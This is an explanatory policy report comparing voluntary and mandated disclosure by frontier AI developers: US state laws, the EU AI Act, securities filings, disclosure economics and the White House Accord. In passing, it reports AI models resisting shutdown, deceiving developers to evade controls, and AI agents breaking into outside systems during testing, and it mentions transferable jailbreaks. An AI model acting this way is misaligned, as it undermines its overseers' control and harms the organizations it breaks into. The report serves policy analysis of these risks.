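# Voluntary and mandated disclosure by frontier AI developers: capabilities, risks and financial reserves

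## What frontier AI developers disclose, and under what obligation

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models at the leading edge of capability. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which is a report on what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it added. Most large developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and handling severe risks. These disclosures were voluntary for years, until the European Union began to require some of them in August 2025. California followed in January 2026, and the laws of New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. A developer that wants to sell shares to the public has further disclosure duties under US securities law.

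It is unclear how much of this law was necessary. A company that wants to protect its reputation has reasons to be candid about its models, but also reasons not to disclose embarrassing test results or low financial reserves. Whether reputation is enough to ensure disclosure depends first on what the developer knows that others don't.

### Why the developer knows more than anyone else

The developer trains the model, runs the first tests and can put the model to work inside the company before anyone outside has seen it. It can test a version with the safeguards switched off, while a paying customer meets only the guarded one. It holds the usage logs and the internal record of what went wrong. It also employs many of the people who could make sense of all this. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, starts from the premise that frontier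 companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, though few people on any side would dispute the premise.)

Customers can try the product on their own tasks, but they learn little from this about whether it could help a stranger break into a network. Investors see the company's accounts and any prospectus it issues. Governments can test models when a developer gives them access, or demand documents when a statute allows it. Bystanders are in the worst position. A hospital whose network goes down in an AI-assisted attack may have had no contract with the developer, and so no chance to ask questions or take its business elsewhere.

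Developers' own knowledge is also incomplete. Users find abilities that the company's testers missed, and a company that has released its model's weights (the numerical parameters that it runs on) cannot monitor how people use them. A duty to disclose reveals only what the developer has looked for, and none of the three state laws requires developers to run a particular test.

### Capabilities, risk positions and reserves

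Three different things go under the heading of disclosure here.

A *safety-relevant capability* is something a model can do that could contribute to serious harm. One example is finding and exploiting previously unknown software vulnerabilities, a risk that Ziosi's report describes as once hypothetical and now documented.

A *risk position* is a developer's exposure, at a given date, to causing harm or suffering loss. The term comes from trading, where a firm's position is what it stands to gain or lose if prices move. For example, a developer has a risk position if it lets an unreleased model write and run code across its internal systems while monitoring only part of that activity. This exposure can change within hours, and a system card dated to the model's release won't show it.

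*Financial reserves* are money set aside, or insurance held, to pay for harm. A policy that paid out up to a billion dollars to the victims of an AI-enabled attack would count. Cash in the bank doesn't count if the company has promised it to someone else. This matters for a company like Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, according to the blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

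### Who receives the information, and who can insist on it

A developer can disclose information to the public, to a regulator in confidence, or to investors. These audiences want different information. The state laws concern harm to outsiders, and all three do not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage to property. Securities law protects shareholders, so the risk of an attack on a power grid belongs in a prospectus because an attack could bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

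Disclosure to investors can also cover AI safety, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows. A company must file this document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the US public, and Anthropic did so on October 26. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing is 335 pages long and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist shutdown, and new models arriving too fast for the company to evaluate them properly. Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The complaint is a fair description of what a prospectus is for, since a risk factor warns buyers that something might happen but need not include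 the test results that would let them judge how likely it is.

The obligation to disclose also varies in strength. A developer may publish by choice, or it may make a pledge, as companies did in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* places that accord among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. The law may also require disclosure and penalize developers that stay silent or make false statements. In practice these categories overlap. Under California's law, the developer writes its own safety framework, but the state can fine it for violating that framework once it is published.

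### The regimes in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is better known as SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, copy most of SB 53's definitions almost word for word.

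All three depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

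The EU's rules are in the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. A Code of Practice for general-purpose models accompanies the Act, and a developer may sign the Code to show that it complies.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | US securities law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 | Since 1933–34 |
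| **Whom it covers** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; the Act presumes "systemic risk", which brings the safety duties, above 10^25 operations | Companies that offer securities to the public or have listed shares |
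| **What the public gets** | Safety framework; transparency report for each model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or mitigate risk | Registration statement; annual and quarterly reports |
| **What an authority gets** | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use (Office of Emergency Services) | Same, plus a statement of ownership (office in the Department of Financial Services) | Same as New York (state emergency management agency; incidents also to the Attorney General) | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents; under the Code, framework and model reports (AI Office) | The public filings, and in some cases earlier drafts in confidence (SEC) |
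| **By when** | Model report at or before deployment; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; internal use every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | As California, but incidents in 72 hours | As New York; audit every year | Notice of a systemic-risk model within 2 weeks; serious incidents "without undue delay", which the Code turns into 2 to 15 days | Before shares go on sale; then quarterly, yearly, and generally within 4 business days for listed events |
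| **Penalty** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering | Same as New York | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Damages to investors; SEC penalties; prison for wilful violations |
| **Reaches capabilities?** | Yes, if tied to catastrophic risk | Yes, same limit | Yes, same limit | Yes, mostly to the AI Office | Only if material to investors |
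| **Reaches risk position?** | In part, mostly in confidence | In part, mostly in confidence | In part, with an outside audit | In part, mostly in confidence | Only if material to investors |
| **Reaches reserves?** | No | No | No | No | Shows cash, debts and commitments |
| **Requires money set aside for catastrophe?** | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Text** | AGORA | New York Legislature | Illinois General Assembly | Regulation 2024/1689, Articles 51–55 and 101 | Securities Act of 1933; Securities Exchange Act of 1934 |

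A "yes" in the capabilities row may mean only that a developer discloses basic product information. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, so a young company with few sales can omit these summaries even if its model is very capable.

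The frameworks must cover ten topics, from cybersecurity to the risks of using models internally, but they don't have to meet any particular standard. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York's wording is slightly stricter, requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new state office can also make rules, which could make the requirements stricter still. In all three states, a developer may rewrite its framework but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

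### What counts as an incident

The definition of a "critical safety incident" probably matters more than the difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline. The state laws list four kinds of incident: unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

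Ziosi's report mentions models that have gained unauthorized access to external databases. If such a break-in injured nobody and cost less than a billion dollars, the developer would have to report it only if the deception clause applied. The theft clause would cover the copying of a frontier model's weights by thieves only if someone was physically harmed. SB 53 has a wider definition that includes stolen weights if the theft damages property, but it appears in the whistleblower chapter, where it helps determine which employees are protected.

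The EU has a lower threshold for reporting incidents. A "serious incident" under the AI Act includes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, for which a first report is due within five days.

The public does not see most of what the authorities learn this way. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. The public instead gets an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information on incidents, starting on January 1, 2027 in California, on January 1, 2028 in New York and by January 1, 2029 in Illinois.

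### Audits, fines and dates

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, but not the separate section on incident reporting. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant without checking whether it reported its incidents.

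Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 2027 as the start date for registration in Illinois and 2028 for the framework and the audit. The statute applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit, so on a plain reading, incident reports and the basic transparency reports are required from January 1, 2027, when the Act takes effect. New York's registration deadline is the same day, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened a registration portal.

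Every frontier developer must report incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clause in each state law names only large frontier developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold for a large developer, the $1 million maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with about 3% for the EU maximum. New York's maximum fines used to be ten times higher, at $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one, until the legislature amended the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under the state laws, and the New York and Illinois Acts expressly rule out a private right of action.

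### The missing reserve

None of the five regimes requires a developer to hold money or insurance against a catastrophe. The state laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at a billion dollars of damage but don't address whether the responsible company could pay that much. New York and Illinois collect money from large developers in advance, but it pays for running the regulator. On their registration forms, a private company must list anyone who owns 5% or more of it, but this doesn't show how much the company could pay.

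Securities law comes closest to requiring disclosure of financial reserves, because a registered company must publish audited accounts. Readers can compare the company's cash with its debts and purchase commitments, but they won't find a fund for disasters that haven't happened. US accounting rules require a company to record a loss when it is probable and can be reasonably estimated, and they don't allow a charge for general business risks. Even when a company records a loss, it doesn't have to put the cash in a separate account. A developer that stays private need not publish such accounts, and if an AI laboratory is part of a much larger listed company, a danger that looks enormous from outside may be immaterial to the group's results.

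### What could still change

*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) confirms that no federal statute overrides the state laws. The leading candidate to do so is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the bill's Democratic sponsor is now reworking it to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. The bill would then set a minimum standard that states could exceed, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the change. California may go further on its own. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes recommendations from November for safety standards and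 continuing oversight of developers, none of which is yet law.

### Why compare AI developers with finance

These laws are too new to show whether concern for reputation would have been enough without them. Finance has a much longer record, because stock exchanges and securities dealers spent decades writing and enforcing their own rules, sometimes with the backing of a government agency. Financial firms resemble AI developers in several relevant ways. A bank's exposures can look sound from outside until they fail, and much of the loss then falls on depositors, trading partners and taxpayers who had no say in the risks taken. The long-standing argument against regulating such firms is that they depend on trust and so have too much to lose by abusing it.

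The comparison with finance is weaker on the harm itself. Financial losses are measured in money, so a supervisor can add up exposures and set a capital requirement, and a court or deposit insurer can often compensate victims in full. Nobody has a comparable unit for a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and no payment can reverse a death. The state definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage, and the lessons of finance apply much better to the second kind.

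## The case for voluntary disclosure

Economists have a precise version of the argument that firms have too much to lose by abusing trust. It holds even if companies are not honest by nature, as long as customers are suspicious. A company that can prove its product is safe has an obvious reason to do so, so customers can infer that a company that offers no proof probably has none.

### How silence unravels

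Suppose five developers sell similar models. If buyers knew everything about the models, they would pay 10 for the least safe one and 30, 50, 70 and 90 for the others. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it, but buyers can't tell the five apart unless the developers publish something.

If all five stay silent, buyers will pay the average, 50, for any of the models. The developers worth 70 and 90 can get more by publishing, so they do. Buyers then know that a silent developer must be one of the other three, whose average is 30, so the developer worth 50 publishes too. The remaining two have an average of 20, so the one worth 30 publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, and buyers can work out that it is worth 10.

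Nobody has to go through these rounds in practice, because buyers and sellers can see where they lead. In any group of silent firms that differ in quality, the best one is worth more than the group's average and gains by disclosing, so the group can't last. Economists call this result unravelling. Sanford Grossman published a version in 1981 about sellers who know the quality of their products. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models buyers who expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable to his product. If markets worked this way, a disclosure law would add only compliance costs.

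The result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and buyers can verify it, so that a firm can stay silent but can't lie. Buyers must also know that the firm has the information, because otherwise they have no reason to hold its silence against it. And they must care enough about the information to pay more for a safer product. Economists have since built models in which one of these conditions fails and some firms stay silent.

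AI developers' business customers probably care about some of the risks. A company that gives an AI agent access to its network would want to know whether similar agents have broken into other people's networks. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes uncertainty about AI risk as a major barrier to adoption by large companies, and notes that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. A seller that has to promise to cover its customers' losses has a strong incentive to find a cheaper way to reassure them. Customers have less reason to pay for information about dangers to strangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

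### Why a company may test more if it can keep the results

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, drop the assumption that buyers know what the firm knows. In their model, each firm makes a product that may harm its customers, but doesn't know at first how dangerous it is. The firm can pay to find out, at a cost that varies between firms. Under a voluntary rule, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether a silent firm found bad results or never investigated.

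The earlier example illustrates this if we add five developers that haven't tested their models, which are worth 50 on average. If the tested developers worth 10 and 30 stay silent along with these five, the average value of a silent developer is about 41. This is high enough to keep those two silent, but too low for the tested developer worth 50 to join them, so the unravelling stops there.

An untested developer now has a good reason to test. If it doesn't, buyers pay it 41. If it does, it has a three-in-five chance of a result of 50, 70 or 90, which it can publish. After a bad result, it can stay silent and still get 41. Testing therefore brings in about 59 on average, so the developer would pay up to 17 for the test. If the law instead required it to publish every result, buyers would know that a silent developer hadn't tested, and they would pay it 50. A developer that tested would also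 get 50 on average, since it would have to publish the bad results along with the good ones, so it would have no reason to spend anything on testing.

The example exaggerates the effect of the mandate. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a test still has value for a firm that must publish the result, because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. Let π(h) be the firm's profit when buyers expect harm of h from its product. Under a mandate, the test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), the average profit with the result known minus the profit when buyers assume average harm. Under a voluntary rule, it is worth E[max(π(h) − π(s), 0)], where s is the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm. The second amount is always larger, because the firm can hide a bad result and because buyers expect more harm from a firm that hasn't tested than they would under a mandate.

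Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but they couldn't find a simple condition for telling which one will be. A mandate brings bad results to buyers' attention and stops them from assuming the worst about firms that haven't tested. A voluntary rule leads to more testing, and so to more good results that buyers can use. An earlier paper, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), found that voluntary disclosure leads to too much spending on information and that society does better by requiring sellers to disclose. This objection may matter less for AI developers, since few people complain that they test their models too much.

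Developers learn more about their models under a voluntary rule, but they share only the good results with buyers. Bad results can still be useful to the developer, because if it discovers that its model can help with a dangerous pathogen, it can add safeguards before release. Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out this benefit because its firms decide how careful to be before they learn about the risk. The case for voluntary testing may therefore be stronger than their model implies, at least for companies that act on what they find.

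The problem would disappear if the government could also decide how much testing companies do. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a disclosure mandate would then be the better rule, but they doubt that regulators know enough to set the tests. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. The state AI laws let developers choose their own tests, so a developer that fears an embarrassing result can avoid it by testing less thoroughly.

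### How liability changes the answer

The analysis so far assumes that the firm does not pay for the harm its product causes. Polinsky and Shavell also consider two liability rules under which it might. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Firms in the model find it cheaper to meet that standard, so they never pay, and customers bear the remaining risk. The comparison between the two disclosure rules therefore stays the same.

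Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm, however careful it was. Customers know that they will receive full compensation, so they have no need to know how risky the product is, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The firm still wants to know, because it will pay the bill, and it sets its price accordingly. Bad news then raises the price and discourages purchases even if nobody publishes it. If customers can also reduce the danger by using the product carefully, the firm may want to publish bad news itself so that they take precautions. (This requires a rule that denies compensation to careless customers, who would otherwise have too little reason to protect themselves.)

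This suggests that instead of mandating disclosure, the law could make AI developers pay for all the harm they cause and let them decide what to publish. That would also help bystanders, who don't appear in the model, as long as developers had to compensate them too. But it works only if the company can pay and money can make up for the injury, and in a large enough catastrophe neither might be true.

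### Private ordering in securities markets

In securities law, the case against mandates is usually called private ordering, meaning that companies, investors and exchanges settle the rules among themselves. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel set it out in the 1980s. They start from the premise that a company selling shares bears the cost of investors' distrust. Suppose a founder is selling a business that would fetch $100 million if investors were sure it had no hidden debts, but only $80 million if they weren't. The founder stands to lose $20 million and would gladly pay $2 million for an audit that removes the doubt. The founder won't pay for a disclosure that costs more than it adds to the price, and investors have no reason to want one, since they would ultimately pay for it.

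A company may also want to commit itself to keep disclosing after it has investors' money. It can do this by listing on an exchange that expels companies for failing to publish accounts. Exchanges compete for listings, and companies have reason to avoid an exchange with lax rules if investors pay less for shares there. Roberta Romano extended this argument to governments in the 1990s. Companies can already choose which state's corporate law governs them, and she proposed giving them a similar choice of securities law, with the federal regime as one option. On this view, a regulator with a monopoly can keep a useless rule for decades because no company can leave and show that the rule is useless.

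AI developers don't have this choice. New York's law covers models deployed in the state, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its headquarters. Offering the choice also calls for more caution in AI than in securities. An investor who buys shares under a weak securities law can ask for a lower price, but a hospital attacked by an AI agent had no say in which law the developer chose.

The closest equivalent for AI comes from customers, insurers and auditors. Moreira Tomei and colleagues express the value of an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the outcome could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Reliable information that narrows the range of outcomes therefore makes the product worth more to a cautious buyer. Insurers can add pressure by charging more for risks they can't assess. Owners of commercial buildings,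 for example, responded to rising premiums by installing new roofs and making other improvements that reduced the risk of damage.

This approach is also limited because the expected return in the formula doesn't include harm to outsiders unless somebody adds it. Moreira Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces can protect society on their own, and they want standardized disclosures so that insurers and customers have information they can use. They allow for anything from complete self-governance to government mandates.

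### Speed, expertise and small companies

A developer can change its tests with each new model, while a legislature may need years to change a definition. Developers' inside knowledge also helps them judge better than regulators which tests are informative. An outsider who writes a detailed rule today could direct effort to a danger that matters less by the time the law takes effect.

The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during testing, provide some evidence for this. The state laws' definitions of a reportable incident exclude most such break-ins, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses them directly. Companies signed the accord within months of the first disclosure of a break-in. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the accord's wording on hacking to incidents that Anthropic,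 Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

Complying with a regulation can also cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $2 million compliance program is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $1 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The revenue threshold in the state laws already addresses much of this concern.

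Trade secrets and security are other reasons to leave the choice to the developer. A detailed account of a model's tests could show competitors how the company trained it, or help attackers get around its safeguards. Since the state laws already allow redactions for these reasons, this is mainly an argument against a stricter mandate.

### The White House Accord

The Accord is the most prominent current attempt to put voluntary commitments into practice in the United States. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, together with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to have four layers of controls and audits:

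1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
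3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but committed to the steps regardless. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave the reputational argument for this commitment. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that he said the aim was to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, and that he called the Accord a start.

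The Accord has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't cover the whole industry. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates for some of these steps. The White House statement, as reported by CNA (2026), gives the companies until December 31, 2026 to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance. In early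 December neither deadline had arrived, so there was no record of compliance to judge.

If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have external auditors a full year before Illinois begins to require an audit, which is a real advantage of a voluntary agreement. However, the Illinois audit has rules on independence and publication that the Accord lacks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but she describes the text accurately.

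The Accord is also a weaker commitment to disclosure than the publicity suggests. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board, and the public learns the results only if the company releases them. Companies with good results may do so, since the unravelling argument implies that they will want customers to see them. But customers can draw conclusions from a company's silence only if they know that an audit took place and what it covered.

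Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Such suits are less of a risk for companies that follow a rule set by law than for companies that agree on one among themselves.

### What happens if a company lies

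Defenders of voluntary disclosure don't propose letting companies lie. US law already bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces the ban. Under its 1983 policy statement, the agency considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A developer that falsely told customers it had run safety tests could break this law even though nobody had required it to mention testing.

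This protection also matters for the economic argument, because unravelling works only if buyers can believe what companies publish. If companies could lie without penalty, the developer worth 10 could claim to be worth 90, and buyers could no longer rely on honest developers' claims. Easterbrook and Fischel likewise thought a rule against fraud helps honest companies by making their claims harder to imitate.

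The FTC's current inquiry shows how the law might apply to AI developers. The news broke one day after the companies signed the Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*), but the agency had taken its first steps before July. A person with knowledge of the inquiry told the New York Times that the agency would look for unfair and deceptive practices by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The newspaper's report, carried by The Indian Express as *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, lists misleading the public about a product's capabilities as one example of a violation. In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas covering security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The day before, eight state attorneys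 general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

Subpoenas let the FTC compare a company's public claims with its internal documents, which customers can't do. Polinsky and Shavell note that the government can also compel testimony under oath, while a private auditor can't and so may never learn what a firm knows. It is still unclear whether the FTC will use these powers to punish a false safety claim. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the investigation without saying whether it had found any violation.

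The penalties may also be modest. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and fines follow if the company breaks the order. More importantly, the law on deception mostly applies to false claims and half-truths. A company that says nothing about a danger has usually not deceived anyone in the legal sense, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish less. The case for voluntary disclosure then depends on customers and investors noticing the silence and punishing the company for it.

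## The case for mandated disclosure

Supporters of mandates accept much of the economics behind voluntary disclosure, but they doubt that customers infer bad news from a company's silence as reliably as the theory assumes. Two standard models from accounting research support this doubt by showing how a company with bad news can stay silent without being fully penalized.

### Where unravelling stops

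Publishing was free in the example of the five developers worth 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost, which for an AI developer could be the work of preparing results that outsiders can check, or the sales it loses when competitors learn from those results. Suppose the cost is 25.

If all five stay silent, buyers pay 50. The developer worth 90 publishes, because it would keep 65. The developer worth 70 would keep only 45, so at first it stays silent. But without the best developer, the silent group's average falls to 40, and the developer worth 70 gains by publishing. The other three average 30. The developer worth 50 would keep 25 if it published and 30 if it didn't, so the process stops. Buyers pay 30 for a model worth 10 because they can't tell it from the one worth 50.

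In general, the cutoff is the value x at which x − c = E[v | v < x], where c is the cost of disclosure and the right-hand side is the average value of all firms below the cutoff. A higher cost moves the cutoff up and lets more firms hide. (The five-developer example also has a second stable outcome. If buyers expect the developer worth 50 to publish, they pay only 20 for a silent one, and it does publish. Verrecchia assumed a bell-shaped spread of values, which leaves only one outcome.)

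Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms can hide bad news even when disclosure is free, as long as investors aren't sure that the firm has any news. A silent firm may simply have nothing to disclose. In the earlier example with five untested developers, buyers would pay about 41 for a silent developer's model, so the two developers with the worst results said nothing. Bad results are easier to hide when more developers are untested. With 45 of them instead of five, buyers would pay almost 49 for a silent developer's model, including the one worth 10.

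Dye's model also suggests a fairly modest mandate, requiring developers only to say which tests they have run. Buyers would then know who was holding back a result, and the unravelling could resume, though a developer could still avoid disclosure by not testing.

Neither model proves that a mandate is worth its cost. If the law forced the three silent developers in the first example to publish, they would spend a total of 75, and buyers would still pay a total of 90 for their models. The expense is justified only if the information improves somebody's decisions. For example, a buyer might keep the worst model away from sensitive work, or someone who isn't a buyer might benefit.

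### What a company leaves out of the calculation

Suppose a developer discovers that its agents can break into software that many hospitals use. Publishing a warning would cost the developer $3 million in staff time and lost sales, and would earn it $1 million in goodwill. The hospitals would save $10 million by fixing the software in time. Publishing would therefore lose the developer $2 million, so it has a financial reason not to publish, even though society would gain a net $8 million. Unravelling doesn't solve this problem, because the hospitals aren't deciding whether to buy the model and can't offer a lower price for it.

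A company discloses when its own benefit b is greater than the cost c. Disclosure is worthwhile for society when b + e is greater than c, where e is the benefit to everyone else. The argument for a mandate concerns cases that meet the second condition but not the first. It assumes that e is positive, which isn't true of information that mainly helps attackers.

The legal scholar John Coffee argued in 1984 that, without mandated disclosure, many investors each pay to find the same facts about a company. Similarly, if a hundred business customers each spend $50,000 on the same safety test of an AI model, together they spend $5 million on a test the developer could run once. Coffee also pointed out that managers' interests differ from those of shareholders, so managers may hide information that shareholders would want published.

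Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer (2000) added that one firm's disclosures help investors value similar firms. Each firm bears the whole cost of its own disclosure but receives only part of the benefit, so firms often disclose too little. In their model, a legal minimum sometimes improves matters.

AI models are similar in this way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can reuse jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) devised for one language model against many others. A developer that reports such a flaw therefore helps its competitors protect their customers, but it alone suffers the embarrassment.

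### Comparable and credible statements

When developers choose their own tests and formats, buyers can be left unable to compare them, even if every developer is honest. Developers can also all be vague about the same things. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them and 15% for the models' effects once in use. These scores show how uneven disclosure was when it was voluntary, though they predate the state laws and Bommasani helped create the index.

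Filings by listed companies provide similar evidence. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,856 filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. The filings were on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce significant events between their regular reports. An AI model classified about two-thirds of those with enough text as positive and 18% as negative. Most were about commercial agreements and financial results, and few mentioned risks or safeguards. This is what one would expect if companies chose their topics with the share price in mind, though they may simply have had more good news to report.

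A mandate can also make statements more believable. Fraud law already punishes some lies, but a disclosure law can also punish a company for not answering. The penalty has to be large enough to make lying unprofitable. If a false safety claim is worth $80 million to a developer and the authorities catch half of such claims, the fine must be more than $160 million. The state AI laws' maximum of $1 million for a first violation falls far short of that, although lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost. Another option is to make a particular person responsible. Anthropic has proposed that each company name an officer responsible for following its safety framework, and that the company confirm before each release that it has put the framework into practice.

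### What developers would report, and to whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system in which the type of information determines who receives it. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, one of the developers that would have to report.

| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs; how customers use the models | Government only |
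| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards and monitoring; security standards; cases in which internal procedures failed | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

The state laws mostly require reports only after death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. This system would also collect reports of near misses, so that other developers could prevent similar accidents. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to take part.

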